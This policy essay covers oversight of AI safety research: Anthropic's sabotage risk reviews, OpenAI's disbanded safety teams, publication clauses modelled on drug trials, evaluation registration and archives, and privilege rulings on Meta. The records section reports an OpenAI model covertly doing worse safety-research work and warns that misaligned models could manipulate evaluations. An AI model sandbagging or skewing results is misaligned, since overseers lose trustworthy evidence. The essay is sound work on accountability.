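Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team works to show how the company's methods for making models safe could fail. The team reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk very low but not negligible. The team and METR, an outside testing group, agreed with that conclusion but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. Anthropic published both reviews with the report, although Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism.

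The exercise also led to changes in how Anthropic trains its models, including steps to make their reasoning easier to monitor. An outside critic might have found the same problems, but insiders can more easily get the training changed.

METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the internal review. This is a useful safeguard because an outsider who has read the draft can notice if the published version leaves out a criticism.

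METR received a draft of the internal review again in 2026, when it assessed Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. One of its criticisms shows why a board should see original findings. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could soon do the work of a junior researcher. The risk report said that none of them thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

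They may have had good reasons, but METR warned that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Anthropic had disclosed the first answers in the model's system card, but someone who read only the risk report would have seen no sign of disagreement.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft a risk report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for developing or releasing models. Afterwards they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models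 add little to risks that exist anyway.

The policy also commits the company to showing the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which makes it hard to remove a finding without anyone noticing. It does less to protect the people who produce the findings. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the work gets enough resources, but the policy sets no minimum and does not state who can dismiss the officer. It requires internal feedback on each risk report but does not require that a separate team provide it.

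The chief executive and the officer can also propose changes to these rules, but the board must approve them. Anthropic issued five versions of the rules between February and July 2026. Revisions can strengthen the checks, as in April, when a change allowed the trust to request an outside review of a risk report (Anthropic, 2026).

### The teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI has repeatedly closed separate teams and moved their staff elsewhere in the company. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, as its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The company said it wanted to integrate the work more deeply into its other research. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety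 had "taken a back seat to shiny products". If Leike was right, the team had no way to make the company keep its promise.

According to Meyer, arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team often went to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sources told Fortune that staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Murati announced her departure in September 2024. An arrangement that depends on one executive to settle such disputes can fail when that person leaves.

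The following month, OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team. Its economists moved under the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who by late 2025 reported to the head of global affairs. In a comment to Fortune, OpenAI praised Brundage's plan to do independent research but did not explain why the team had to close.

OpenAI also closed the mission alignment team it had set up in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". This closure matters less for safety research, because the team's stated purpose was to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone.

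OpenAI's reason for closing Superalignment is serious, because researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems earlier and help fix them. The company still does safety research and publishes some unwelcome results. But when a team closes, its members get new managers, who can give them other work. Without a list of the team's unfinished studies, outsiders can't tell which ones continued.

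### A specimen charter for a safety research unit

This charter lets researchers work inside product teams while the unit's head keeps control of their studies. A company could adjust the suggested time limits.

1. The chief executive proposes a head of safety research, and the board makes the appointment. Only the board can dismiss the head, after hearing from them in person.
2. Each year the board sets the unit's budget and its share of computing power. Executives cannot reduce either one without the board's consent.
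3. The head decides which studies to start. Product teams may suggest studies and comment on plans.
4. Product teams give the unit the data and model access it asks for within five working days, or explain to the board in writing why they refuse.
5. Only the head can close a study, and must record the date and the reason. The chief executive may suspend an experiment that is itself dangerous for up to 14 days, and only the board can extend the suspension.
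6. The unit sends every serious finding to the chief executive, the product team and the board on the same day. Others may attach comments but may not change the text.
7. Researchers may work inside product teams, but the head of safety research sets their tasks and judges their performance.
8. No one in the unit receives a bonus that depends on a launch or on sales. The company fixes share awards in advance and cannot reduce them because of a finding.
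9. Internal audit checks every year whether the company has followed this charter, and reports directly to the board.
10. Only the board can change this charter or close the unit. Before a closure, the head gives the board a list of unfinished studies, and the board decides who will complete each one. The company publishes its reasons within 30 days.

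## Writing publication rights that survive an unwelcome result

A charter like that one gets a finding to the board, but it doesn't let researchers tell anyone outside the company. For that they need a publication right in their contracts before the work begins, because a company that has already seen a bad result has little reason to grant one.

### The parts of a publication clause

A veto lets a company stop a paper permanently, while a review period only lets it delay the paper and a redaction right only lets it remove parts. But loose wording can turn either of the last two into a veto. A review without a deadline can go on for years, and a right to remove "confidential information" can let the company remove the main result if the contract defines all the data as confidential.

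Some sponsors still hold an outright veto over publication. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, the 2026 protocol for a trial of donated disc tissue to treat back pain, makes all data the "exclusive property of the sponsor" (the organisation responsible for the trial) and bars investigators from publishing without its "prior written consent". The sponsor plans to publish within 12 months of the trial's end, but only "in its sole discretion". Betty Dong signed a similar clause for the Synthroid study in 1988.

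*PrImary decompressive Craniectomy in AneurySmal Subarachnoid hemOrrhage (PICASSO) trial*, a trial of brain surgery after a haemorrhage, has less restrictive publication terms. The sponsor and the investigators must all agree before anyone publishes, but the terms exclude "any veto right or right of censorship", and nobody may refuse "without good reason". However, the published terms set no deadline and name nobody to judge whether a reason is good, and the parties' separate contracts take precedence over them.

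A clause for an AI company's safety researchers has to settle the same points. The company will normally own the data, and researchers can accept this if they have a guaranteed right to analyse everything relevant to the study until the paper is published. Without that access, a right to publish is of little use. Duke Health reported that in a 2002 survey of US medical schools, a median of only 1% of contracts for multicentre trials required that authors have independent access to all the data. Most gave researchers the data from their own site, which can't reveal a danger that appears only in the combined data.

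Publication should not require anyone's consent. If the company has not replied by the deadline, the researcher may publish. The clock should start when the researcher sends the text, since a company that decides when a draft is "complete" can postpone the start indefinitely. In 2001, the editors of leading medical journals suggested a review period of 30 to 60 days, enough time to file for a patent.

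Researchers should be free to reject the company's comments on a paper. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* found that investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments in about a third of the Danish trials it examined. Such a requirement lets a sponsor alter a paper without blocking it. The company should be able to require cuts only for reasons on a fixed list, such as dangerous instructions, personal data, an unfixed security flaw, or a trade secret that readers don't need in order to understand the result. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit should not be on the list. The published text should mark each cut and give the reason for it.

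An arbitrator both sides accepted in advance can settle disputes by a fixed date. The company should also promise not to sue or discipline anyone who publishes under the clause, and to pay for a researcher's legal defence if someone else sues.

Finally, the right to publish must continue after the researcher leaves the company. A departing researcher cannot take users' conversations, but can finish the paper through supervised access or hand it to a named colleague. A severance agreement should not be able to cancel the right, because the company could then pay for the researcher's silence when the researcher most needs the money.

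### What drug-trial contracts contained

In 2006, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues published in JAMA the first of three studies of such clauses in trial protocols. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) recounts that they used Danish protocols because they could not get access to British ones. They examined 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994–95. In 22 of them, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had other constraints, such as a requirement that the paper represent the company's views. None of the published articles mentioned any of these constraints.

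The team also looked at 44 protocols from 2004. By then 61% gave the company ownership or approval, according to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study. A national drug industry body accused the researchers of scientific misconduct. But when Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied a much larger sample from other countries, they found constraints about as often:

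| Protocols approved | Company-sponsored trials | Share with limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1994–95 | 44 | 91% |
| Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | 417 | 92% |
| Denmark, 2004 | 44 | 93% |
| Denmark, 2012–13 | 32 | 91% |

The 417 trials are those whose protocols mentioned publication terms. Another 130 company-sponsored protocols did not, though some of those trials may have had terms in a separate contract. Kasenda and colleagues started from 647 protocols, including some for trials that academics ran with a company's help. Constraints were much rarer in those academic-led trials. Of the 39 whose protocols mentioned terms, only ten gave the company a right to disapprove or review a paper.

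These figures include clauses that gave the company only a right to comment, so they overstate how often it could block a paper. Kasenda and colleagues first sorted vetoes and review rights into separate categories, then merged them, partly because the wording was so ambiguous. If trained reviewers could not reliably tell a veto from a right to comment, many of the investigators who signed probably couldn't either.

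The resulting articles seldom disclosed these terms. Kasenda and colleagues found 268 published trials whose protocols described a publication agreement, and 197 of the articles did not mention it. Another 25 articles suggested that their authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction.

In a 2005 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and colleagues asked 122 US medical schools which terms they would accept from companies sponsoring trials, and 107 responded. About 85% said they would refuse to let a company revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. These answers are more reassuring than the European protocols, but administrators were describing their own standards, and a school that refuses a veto may still accept a review period. Companies could also take their trials to a school with looser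 rules.

None of this research shows how often companies used their powers. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators whether anyone had stopped or changed a paper. They found publications for 61% of the trials with a constraint and 72% of those without one, but only 39 protocols were free of constraints, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Even an unused veto can prevent publication, if researchers don't write papers that they expect the company to reject.

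### The medical journals' rule

Journal editors have some power too, because researchers and drug companies want to publish in leading journals. In 2001 members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that they would not publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Under ICMJE's current guidance, *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, authors should avoid agreements that limit their access to the data or their freedom to publish "when and where they choose". They should declare any restrictions on submitting the paper, and a journal may ask to see the contract in confidence. In January 2026 ICMJE (2026) added that sponsored research agreements should expressly give authors access to the supporting data.

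The rule helps a researcher who is negotiating a contract, since a company that insists on a veto may lose the chance of a prestigious publication. It is a much weaker check on what companies do. Editors mostly rely on what authors tell them, and the 18 misleading statements that Kasenda and colleagues found got into print anyway. The rule also cannot help when a company blocks a paper entirely, because no editor receives it.

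AI companies depend less on journals because they can publish safety studies on their own websites, where no editor asks who controlled the data. Conferences that accept their papers could adopt the medical rule and require authors to disclose any power the company had over the text. This would take little effort, but it would cover only the papers that companies wanted to present.

### Registration and the heart trials

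A publication right helps only a researcher who wants to publish a result. Public registration can expose a study that everyone involved has agreed to drop. Under ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, journals should consider a trial only if it was publicly registered by the time the first patient consented to take part. An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, includes the study's purpose, design, and primary and secondary outcomes. With such an entry for Study 329, any reader could have seen that four of its published outcomes were not in the original plan.

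The best-known evidence that registration changes results is Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

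Researchers who must name their main outcome in advance cannot pick the most flattering one afterwards. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been able to present those measures as the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

The drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but registration may not be the cause. Every trial in the later group was both newer and registered, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out fairly well the explanation that newer trials compared drugs with other effective treatments, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They take more seriously the explanation that ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder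 for any added treatment to show a benefit. The funder had also become much more involved in designing and running its trials.

The trial dates raise a further doubt, because 12 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Those researchers registered their trials before publishing, but cannot have done so before starting. Some may have fixed their outcomes early in a private protocol, in which case the protocol, rather than the public registry, held them to those outcomes.

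Kaplan and Irvin state that their study cannot show causation. The study still gives good reason to expect that registration makes selective reporting harder, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much a similar scheme would change the results AI companies report. The trials were also publicly funded, and drug companies may respond differently to registration.

Registration can fail too. *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, by Nelson, Tse and colleagues, lists problems that earlier researchers found: incomplete entries, trials registered late or not at all, and published outcomes that differed from the registered ones. A registry makes it possible to detect a switched outcome, but only if someone compares the entry with the paper.

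### Missing results in the US registry

US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whether or not a journal publishes them. On March 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to have missed this requirement. The messages concerned more than 3,000 trials, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026) reports that 29.6% of the studies past their deadline had no results posted. That figure excludes the earliest human trials and small feasibility studies of devices.

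Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that "far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but the 29.6% figure does not prove this. It includes researchers as well as companies, and the agency cannot tell whether a result is missing because it was unfavorable, because a form was unfinished or because nobody had time to write up the study. Whatever the reason, people who need the result go without it.

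The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Citeline (2026), but the messages were reminders rather than formal enforcement. The FDA was still able to count the missing results and write to the people responsible because the registry lists the studies that should have reported results, but no such list exists for AI companies.

### What AI companies let their researchers publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors, or that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. One said the company now "cares more about product and less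 about getting research results out".

An embargo with an end date is a long review period. Six months may be reasonable for a new training method that a rival could copy, but it is much too long for a warning about a model in use, which the company may have replaced by the time the paper appears. The approvals are a bigger threat to an unwelcome finding. If several people must each approve a paper, any one of them can block it, and they have a commercial reason to do so when it makes Gemini look unsafe.

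This account comes from people who spoke to a newspaper, and it does not show how the rules apply to safety papers. DeepMind has continued to publish safety work, including a roughly 100-page paper on its approach to the safety of very advanced AI.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. An anonymous former policy researcher there said that approval took more steps than before and that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. One of Lehane's former colleagues gave Sun a similar account of the economic research. Another former employee said that the now-closed Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish.

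Accounts from Anthropic are more favourable. One of its researchers said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although some work stayed private. More recently, another described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things" and said that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both researchers are unnamed and were describing their own employer. If they are right, Anthropic's researchers have more freedom in practice than many drug-trial investigators had on paper. But that freedom depends on the current managers' permission, and a researcher could not enforce it against their successors.

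### Registering an AI safety evaluation

Registering an evaluation would mean writing down, before the main run, the choices that could later change the answer. For the invented chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines, an entry might contain:

- the question: how often does the chatbot tell people to stop at once a drug that they should come off slowly?
- the exact version of the model, its hidden instructions, and which safeguards are switched on
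- the test: 10,000 questions, how the researchers chose them, and how many answers they will collect for each
- the main outcome, with written rules for what counts as dangerous advice
- the classifier's setting, and how many of its verdicts people will check
- every pilot run so far, including abandoned ones
- the date by which the team will report a result or explain why it stopped

The list of pilot runs matters more for AI than for medicine because an AI company can repeat a chatbot test in an afternoon. It could secretly run the test 20 times to find the best design, which a drug company cannot do with a four-year trial.

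Publishing the test questions in advance would spoil the test, because developers could train the model to pass it. Instead, an outside registrar could keep the full entry sealed and publish only its title, its date and a hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one word of the file would change the code. The registrar would open the entry when the result came out, or at the reporting deadline if none had.

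Safety teams run far too many quick experiments to register them all, and a rule requiring it would probably lead people to fill in the forms carelessly. A company could require registration only for evaluations that feed into a release decision or support a public claim about safety. Researchers could still change the plan when something went wrong, as long as they recorded the date and the reason. They could also report unplanned findings, labelled as such.

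A company could avoid the duty by calling an important study exploratory. Internal audit could check for this by tracing the evidence behind selected release decisions back to the registry. The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline is not enough by itself, so the registrar should automatically publish a list of overdue entries.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

The most serious objection to a publication right is that some safety findings are information hazards, and nobody can recall a paper once people have copied it. Wrongly cutting a passage does less damage, because the company can restore it later. This is a good argument for withholding a disputed passage until someone has ruled on it, but not for letting the company decide.

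A neutral reviewer could instead decide which cuts to allow. The reviewer would read the whole text in confidence and check only that each cut fell under one of the grounds in the contract and went no further than necessary. Some outside evaluators of AI models already publish under terms that allow the company limited redactions. The reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a hazard, and a fixed fee from the company so that ruling against it doesn't cost the reviewer money. For a few subjects, such as biological weapons, the main finding itself may be dangerous. The reviewer could then approve a short public statement that the problem exists and send the details to the government.

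Competition is harder to deal with because safety research can also improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it to make models safer, but it also helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. A company that had to publish every such method would be giving its engineering to rivals, and might do less safety research as a result.

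A publication right can set different rules for methods and for measurements of harm. The company could keep a new training technique secret for six months, or longer if it showed the reviewer that rivals would gain from it, but it would have to release the rate at which its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Competitors would learn little engineering from that number, but they could use it in their advertising, and a company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that hides them. A reviewer cannot prevent this damage, because it comes from the finding being true. Companies could reduce the damage by all accepting the same duty to publish.

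### A specimen calendar

Suppose the chatbot's maker has agreed to a 30-day review and a neutral reviewer. One of its researchers finishes the registered test and finds that one in 2,000 answers is dangerous.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the finding to the chief executive, the product team and the board, and starts writing the paper. |
| 21 | The researcher sends the draft to the company and the reviewer on the same day. The 30-day review begins. |
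| 51 | The review ends. The company has corrected one error and asked for three cuts. |
| 56 | The researcher accepts one cut and disputes the other two. The reviewer has 14 days to decide. |
| 70 | The reviewer rules, and both sides are bound by the ruling. |
| 77 | The researcher publishes, after a week in which the company can prepare its response. |

The company first asks to remove the exact phrasings that most reliably produce the dangerous advice. The researcher agrees, because readers can understand the finding without them. The company also asks to remove the names of the drugs, arguing that someone could use the list to hurt a patient. The reviewer rejects this cut, because doctors already know which drugs people must come off slowly, and patients need the names to know whether the warning applies to them.

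The last request is to replace "one in 2,000" with "rare", because rivals could quote the number. The contract does not list commercial embarrassment as a ground for changes, so the number stays. If the company had not replied by day 51, the researcher could have published the whole draft immediately. If the reviewer had missed the deadline on day 70, the paper would have appeared on day 77 without the disputed passages, and the researcher could have added them after a later ruling.

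Eleven weeks is short compared with the six years Dong's paper took, but at 5,000 dangerous answers a week, the chatbot would still give about 55,000 between the finding and the paper. The product team therefore has to start on a fix on day 0, and if it can't finish within days, the company should warn users straight away. If the company has neither fixed the fault nor warned anyone by day 7, the researcher should be able to ask the reviewer to approve a one-paragraph public notice within 48 hours, with the full paper to follow on the normal schedule.

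## Keeping records that cannot be quietly changed or hidden

An auditor or a neutral reviewer can check a finding only if the company has kept the original data unchanged. Laboratories that test drugs and chemicals on animals have had to follow detailed record-keeping rules since 1979, because one of the largest had been making up results.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory near Chicago, tested products for the companies that made them. Monsanto used the laboratory's animal studies to defend PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. According to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training course for quality assurance staff, Industrial Bio-Test ran over 35% of the toxicology tests for many of the medicines, pesticides and food additives that the FDA had approved.

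Mistakes and inconsistencies in the safety data made the FDA suspicious, so it sent an expert to the laboratory. The expert found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data, and records that were false or invented. *Faking It*, a 1983 magazine article by Schneider, describes a large animal room that staff called the "Swamp". Its automatic watering system, installed in 1970, rarely worked properly. Faulty nozzles sprayed the cages with a cold mist and left a pool four inches deep on the floor. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. Researchers could learn nothing about the chemical under test from deaths like these, so an honest laboratory would have had to report that the study had failed.

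In March 1977, FDA leaders testified at a U.S. Senate hearing (U.S. Senate, 1977). According to RQA, a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories. Industrial Bio-Test paid a heavy fine and closed, and some of its senior staff went to prison. The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules took effect in June 1979.

### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) requires every study to have an approved written protocol that sets out its aims and methods. The study director can change the protocol, but must sign and date the change, explain it, and keep it with the original. Anyone who corrects a data entry must leave the old entry readable and add the reason, the date and their own name or initials. Mistakes in the final report must be corrected in a signed amendment that identifies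 the part it corrects, so the laboratory can't simply replace the report with a new version.

The laboratory must keep the raw data, protocols and reports in an archive. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Storage and retrieval of records and data*, a named person is responsible for the archive, only authorised staff may enter it, and an index lets people find things quickly. The laboratory may pay a commercial archive to hold the material. FDA's *Records and Reports* shows that the EPA's version also covers correspondence about how to interpret the data. Under that version, a laboratory would have to keep on file an argument like the one at DuPont over which liver readings counted as normal.

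The retention periods are a weak point. A laboratory may choose the shortest that applies: two years after the FDA approves the product, five years after the company submits the results, or two years after the end of a study that is never submitted. The laboratory can therefore discard the records of an abandoned study after two years, although this is the kind of study a company is most likely to want to hide. Merck's and DuPont's findings took far longer than that to come to light.

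FDA inspectors may enter the laboratory and copy its records, and the agency won't consider a study from a laboratory that refuses. Inspectors do not normally see the quality assurance unit's own notes on problems, an exception meant to encourage its staff to write frankly.

Inspectors can still miss fraud. An FDA agent had made many visits over a decade to the Houston office of Cetero Research, which ran studies for drug companies. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that he returned in May 2010 to investigate a former employee's allegation that the company had tampered with records. The agency later announced that years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless.

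Able Laboratories, a drug maker, passed several FDA inspections before investigators uncovered large-scale falsification in 2005. The fraud centred on the computer system that recorded its chemical tests, according to Chromatography Online (2025), and is one reason regulators no longer accept a paper printout as the official record. A printout shows only the final number, without the earlier numbers kept in an audit trail, which automatically lists who changed what and when.

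### What an AI company would have to keep

If someone doubts the finding about the invented chatbot two years after the test, running the test again won't settle the matter. The company may have retired the model, and even the same model can answer a question differently each time. To check the finding, they need the original transcripts, including the chatbot's hidden instructions, the time of each answer, and the verdicts of the classifier and of the people who checked it. They also need the evaluation code and its settings, including how strict the classifier was.

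The company should also keep the exact version of the model, along with the safeguards that were switched on. Without that version, nobody can test whether an odd result came from the model or from a fault in the code.

The archive should include failed runs. If staff may delete a run that crashed after 300 questions, they can also stop any run that is going badly, call it a crash, and delete it. The archive should also keep drafts with their edit history, which shows who softened the wording and when. Decisions to stop a study belong there too, including when a manager turns down a proposal before any work begins.

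AI models now do some of this research themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations and safety research among the sensitive tasks that companies give to models, and warns that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate the results. OpenAI has already found one of its models covertly doing worse work on safety research. The archive therefore needs to include each agent's instructions, the commands it ran, the files it changed and the output it received. It should also include any reasoning the agent wrote down, but the commands are better evidence because a model's explanation of its work can be wrong or misleading. The agent must not be able to edit its own log. The record should also show which of the agent's results a person checked.

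### What the storage would cost

Storage is cheap for most of these records. The estimate below covers one year of a programme that tests the chatbot on medicines, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Each run asks 10,000 questions and collects 20 answers to each. An answer, with its hidden instructions, reasoning and verdicts, takes up 20 kilobytes.
- The team makes 50 runs, including pilots and failures.
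- AI agents complete 25,000 work sessions, each with a log of 10 megabytes.
- The model consists of a trillion numbers of two bytes each, and the team tests 12 versions.
- Storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, and the company keeps two copies of everything for ten years.

| Item | Size in terabytes | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Code, settings, drafts and decisions | 0.01 | $50 |
| Transcripts of all 50 runs | 0.2 | $960 |
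| AI agents' work logs | 0.25 | $1,200 |
| Every real question about medicines in a year, with its answer | 10.4 | $50,000 |
| 12 full model versions | 24 | $115,000 |
| The model's internal activity during one run | 1,200 | $5.8 million |

The first three items cost about $2,200 in total and are enough to expose most of the changes described above. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason for a company not to keep them.

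The last row assumes that the company records 2 megabytes of internal signals for each of the 600 million tokens (pieces of words) in a run. It rarely needs to record them, because it can recompute them from the saved model and the transcripts. Model versions are expensive to store, but a company has other reasons to keep the ones it releases, and it may be able to store only the differences between similar versions.

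Staff would cost far more than disks. At $200,000 a year, an archivist would cost the company $2 million over ten years. But one archivist could serve many programmes, and software can do most of the filing if it saves each run automatically.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, but the chapter sets no period for this, and they may wait to compile the information until the AI Office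 asks for it.

The AI Office also receives a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Every updated report must come with a version number, a date, and a list of what changed and why. This makes it hard to rewrite a report quietly after the AI Office has seen it, but it does not cover earlier drafts. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, companies must also keep earlier versions of their general model documentation for at least ten years.

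California's duty is much narrower. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) lets a developer cut trade secrets and other sensitive details from the documents it must publish. The developer must describe and justify each cut, as far as it safely can, and keep what it cut for five years. Large developers also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

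| Record | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of evaluations and their results | 10 years after market release | No period set |
| Records of serious incidents | 5 years | No period set |
| Text cut from a published document | No period set | 5 years |
| Raw transcripts, failed runs and drafts | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |

A company could obey both the EU code and SB 53 and still delete everything an outsider would need to reconstruct a finding. The EU code calls for a description of each evaluation, but the company writes that description itself. The code's ten-year retention period starts when a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how long a company must keep the results for a model it uses only internally. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does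 over $1 billion in damage, so the chatbot's scattered bad advice falls outside it. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but such a statement is hard to prove false once the data are deleted.

A better rule would start the retention period on the day a study ends, whether the study was completed or abandoned and whether or not the company releases the model. Ten years would have been long enough for the Paxil and Vioxx documents, but not for DuPont's.

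### How lawyers can hide research

Legal privilege can keep parts of even a complete archive hidden from courts and regulators. Privilege has a good purpose, because people who can speak freely to a lawyer are more likely to hear that their plan is illegal and drop it.

Companies can stretch legal privilege to cover ordinary research. A manager can copy a lawyer into every email about a study, or have the legal department commission the study so that the results look like part of its legal advice. At 3M, company lawyers assigned some of Jim Johnson's early work. Copying in a lawyer does not make a test result privileged, but an outsider still has to learn that the document exists and then persuade a judge to order its release.

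Privilege also has limits. It covers what the client and the lawyer said to each other, not the facts they discussed. A client who reveals the advice to outsiders can lose the protection. Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. Some courts extend this exception to other serious misconduct, such as destroying evidence.

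### The rulings on Meta's internal research

On October 23, 2025, a judge in the District of Columbia applied this exception to Meta, which the District was suing over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta had handed over four documents by mistake, then demanded them back as privileged. The documents were messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits.

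The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. The third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers. The fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation researchers were preparing for executives. Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability.

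Probable cause is a low standard. Williams said she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice, and she rejected the District's other arguments, including that Meta had waived its privilege through public statements. Meta disagreed with the ruling. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), the company said that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

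Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, and Meta took the dispute to the District's Court of Appeals. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, supported Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argued that lawyers routinely warn staff about careless wording, such as presenting one employee's guess as the company's conclusion, and that almost any advice on reducing legal risk could be said to "obscure" liability. They also objected that Williams had not considered sworn statements from the employees.

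These are strong points. A researcher who writes "this is negligence" in the margin of a draft is making a legal judgement they may not be qualified to make, and a lawyer should be able to tell them so in private. A useful rule has to distinguish such advice from removing a measurement because an investigator might use it.

The appeals court denied Meta's petition in July 2026. It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding of fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). That standard is much harder to meet than showing that Williams was wrong, so the decision does not fully endorse her reasoning.

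Two courts in California had already examined the same four documents in January and upheld the privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal court's reasoning. Meta confirmed that it still had versions of the research documents from before and after the lawyers' advice. The court found that nobody had destroyed evidence, because anyone could compare the versions and see the changes. It let Meta keep the advice secret but ordered the company to produce the versions, and warned that the ruling would have no basis if they turned out not to exist.

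The California ruling may be the more useful of the two for anyone designing an archive. Saved versions let the plaintiffs see what had changed without reading any legal advice, and they also gave Meta its best defence. In August 2026 a federal magistrate judge went further and ordered Meta to hand over data on who had edited and viewed dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*.

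A trial that month showed how lawyers' edits can keep a finding from a company's own leaders. Law360's *'News To Me'* reports evidence from the states suing Meta that in-house lawyers removed data from a presentation on teenage safety before the head of Instagram saw it, in order to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". He told the court, "this is all news to me."

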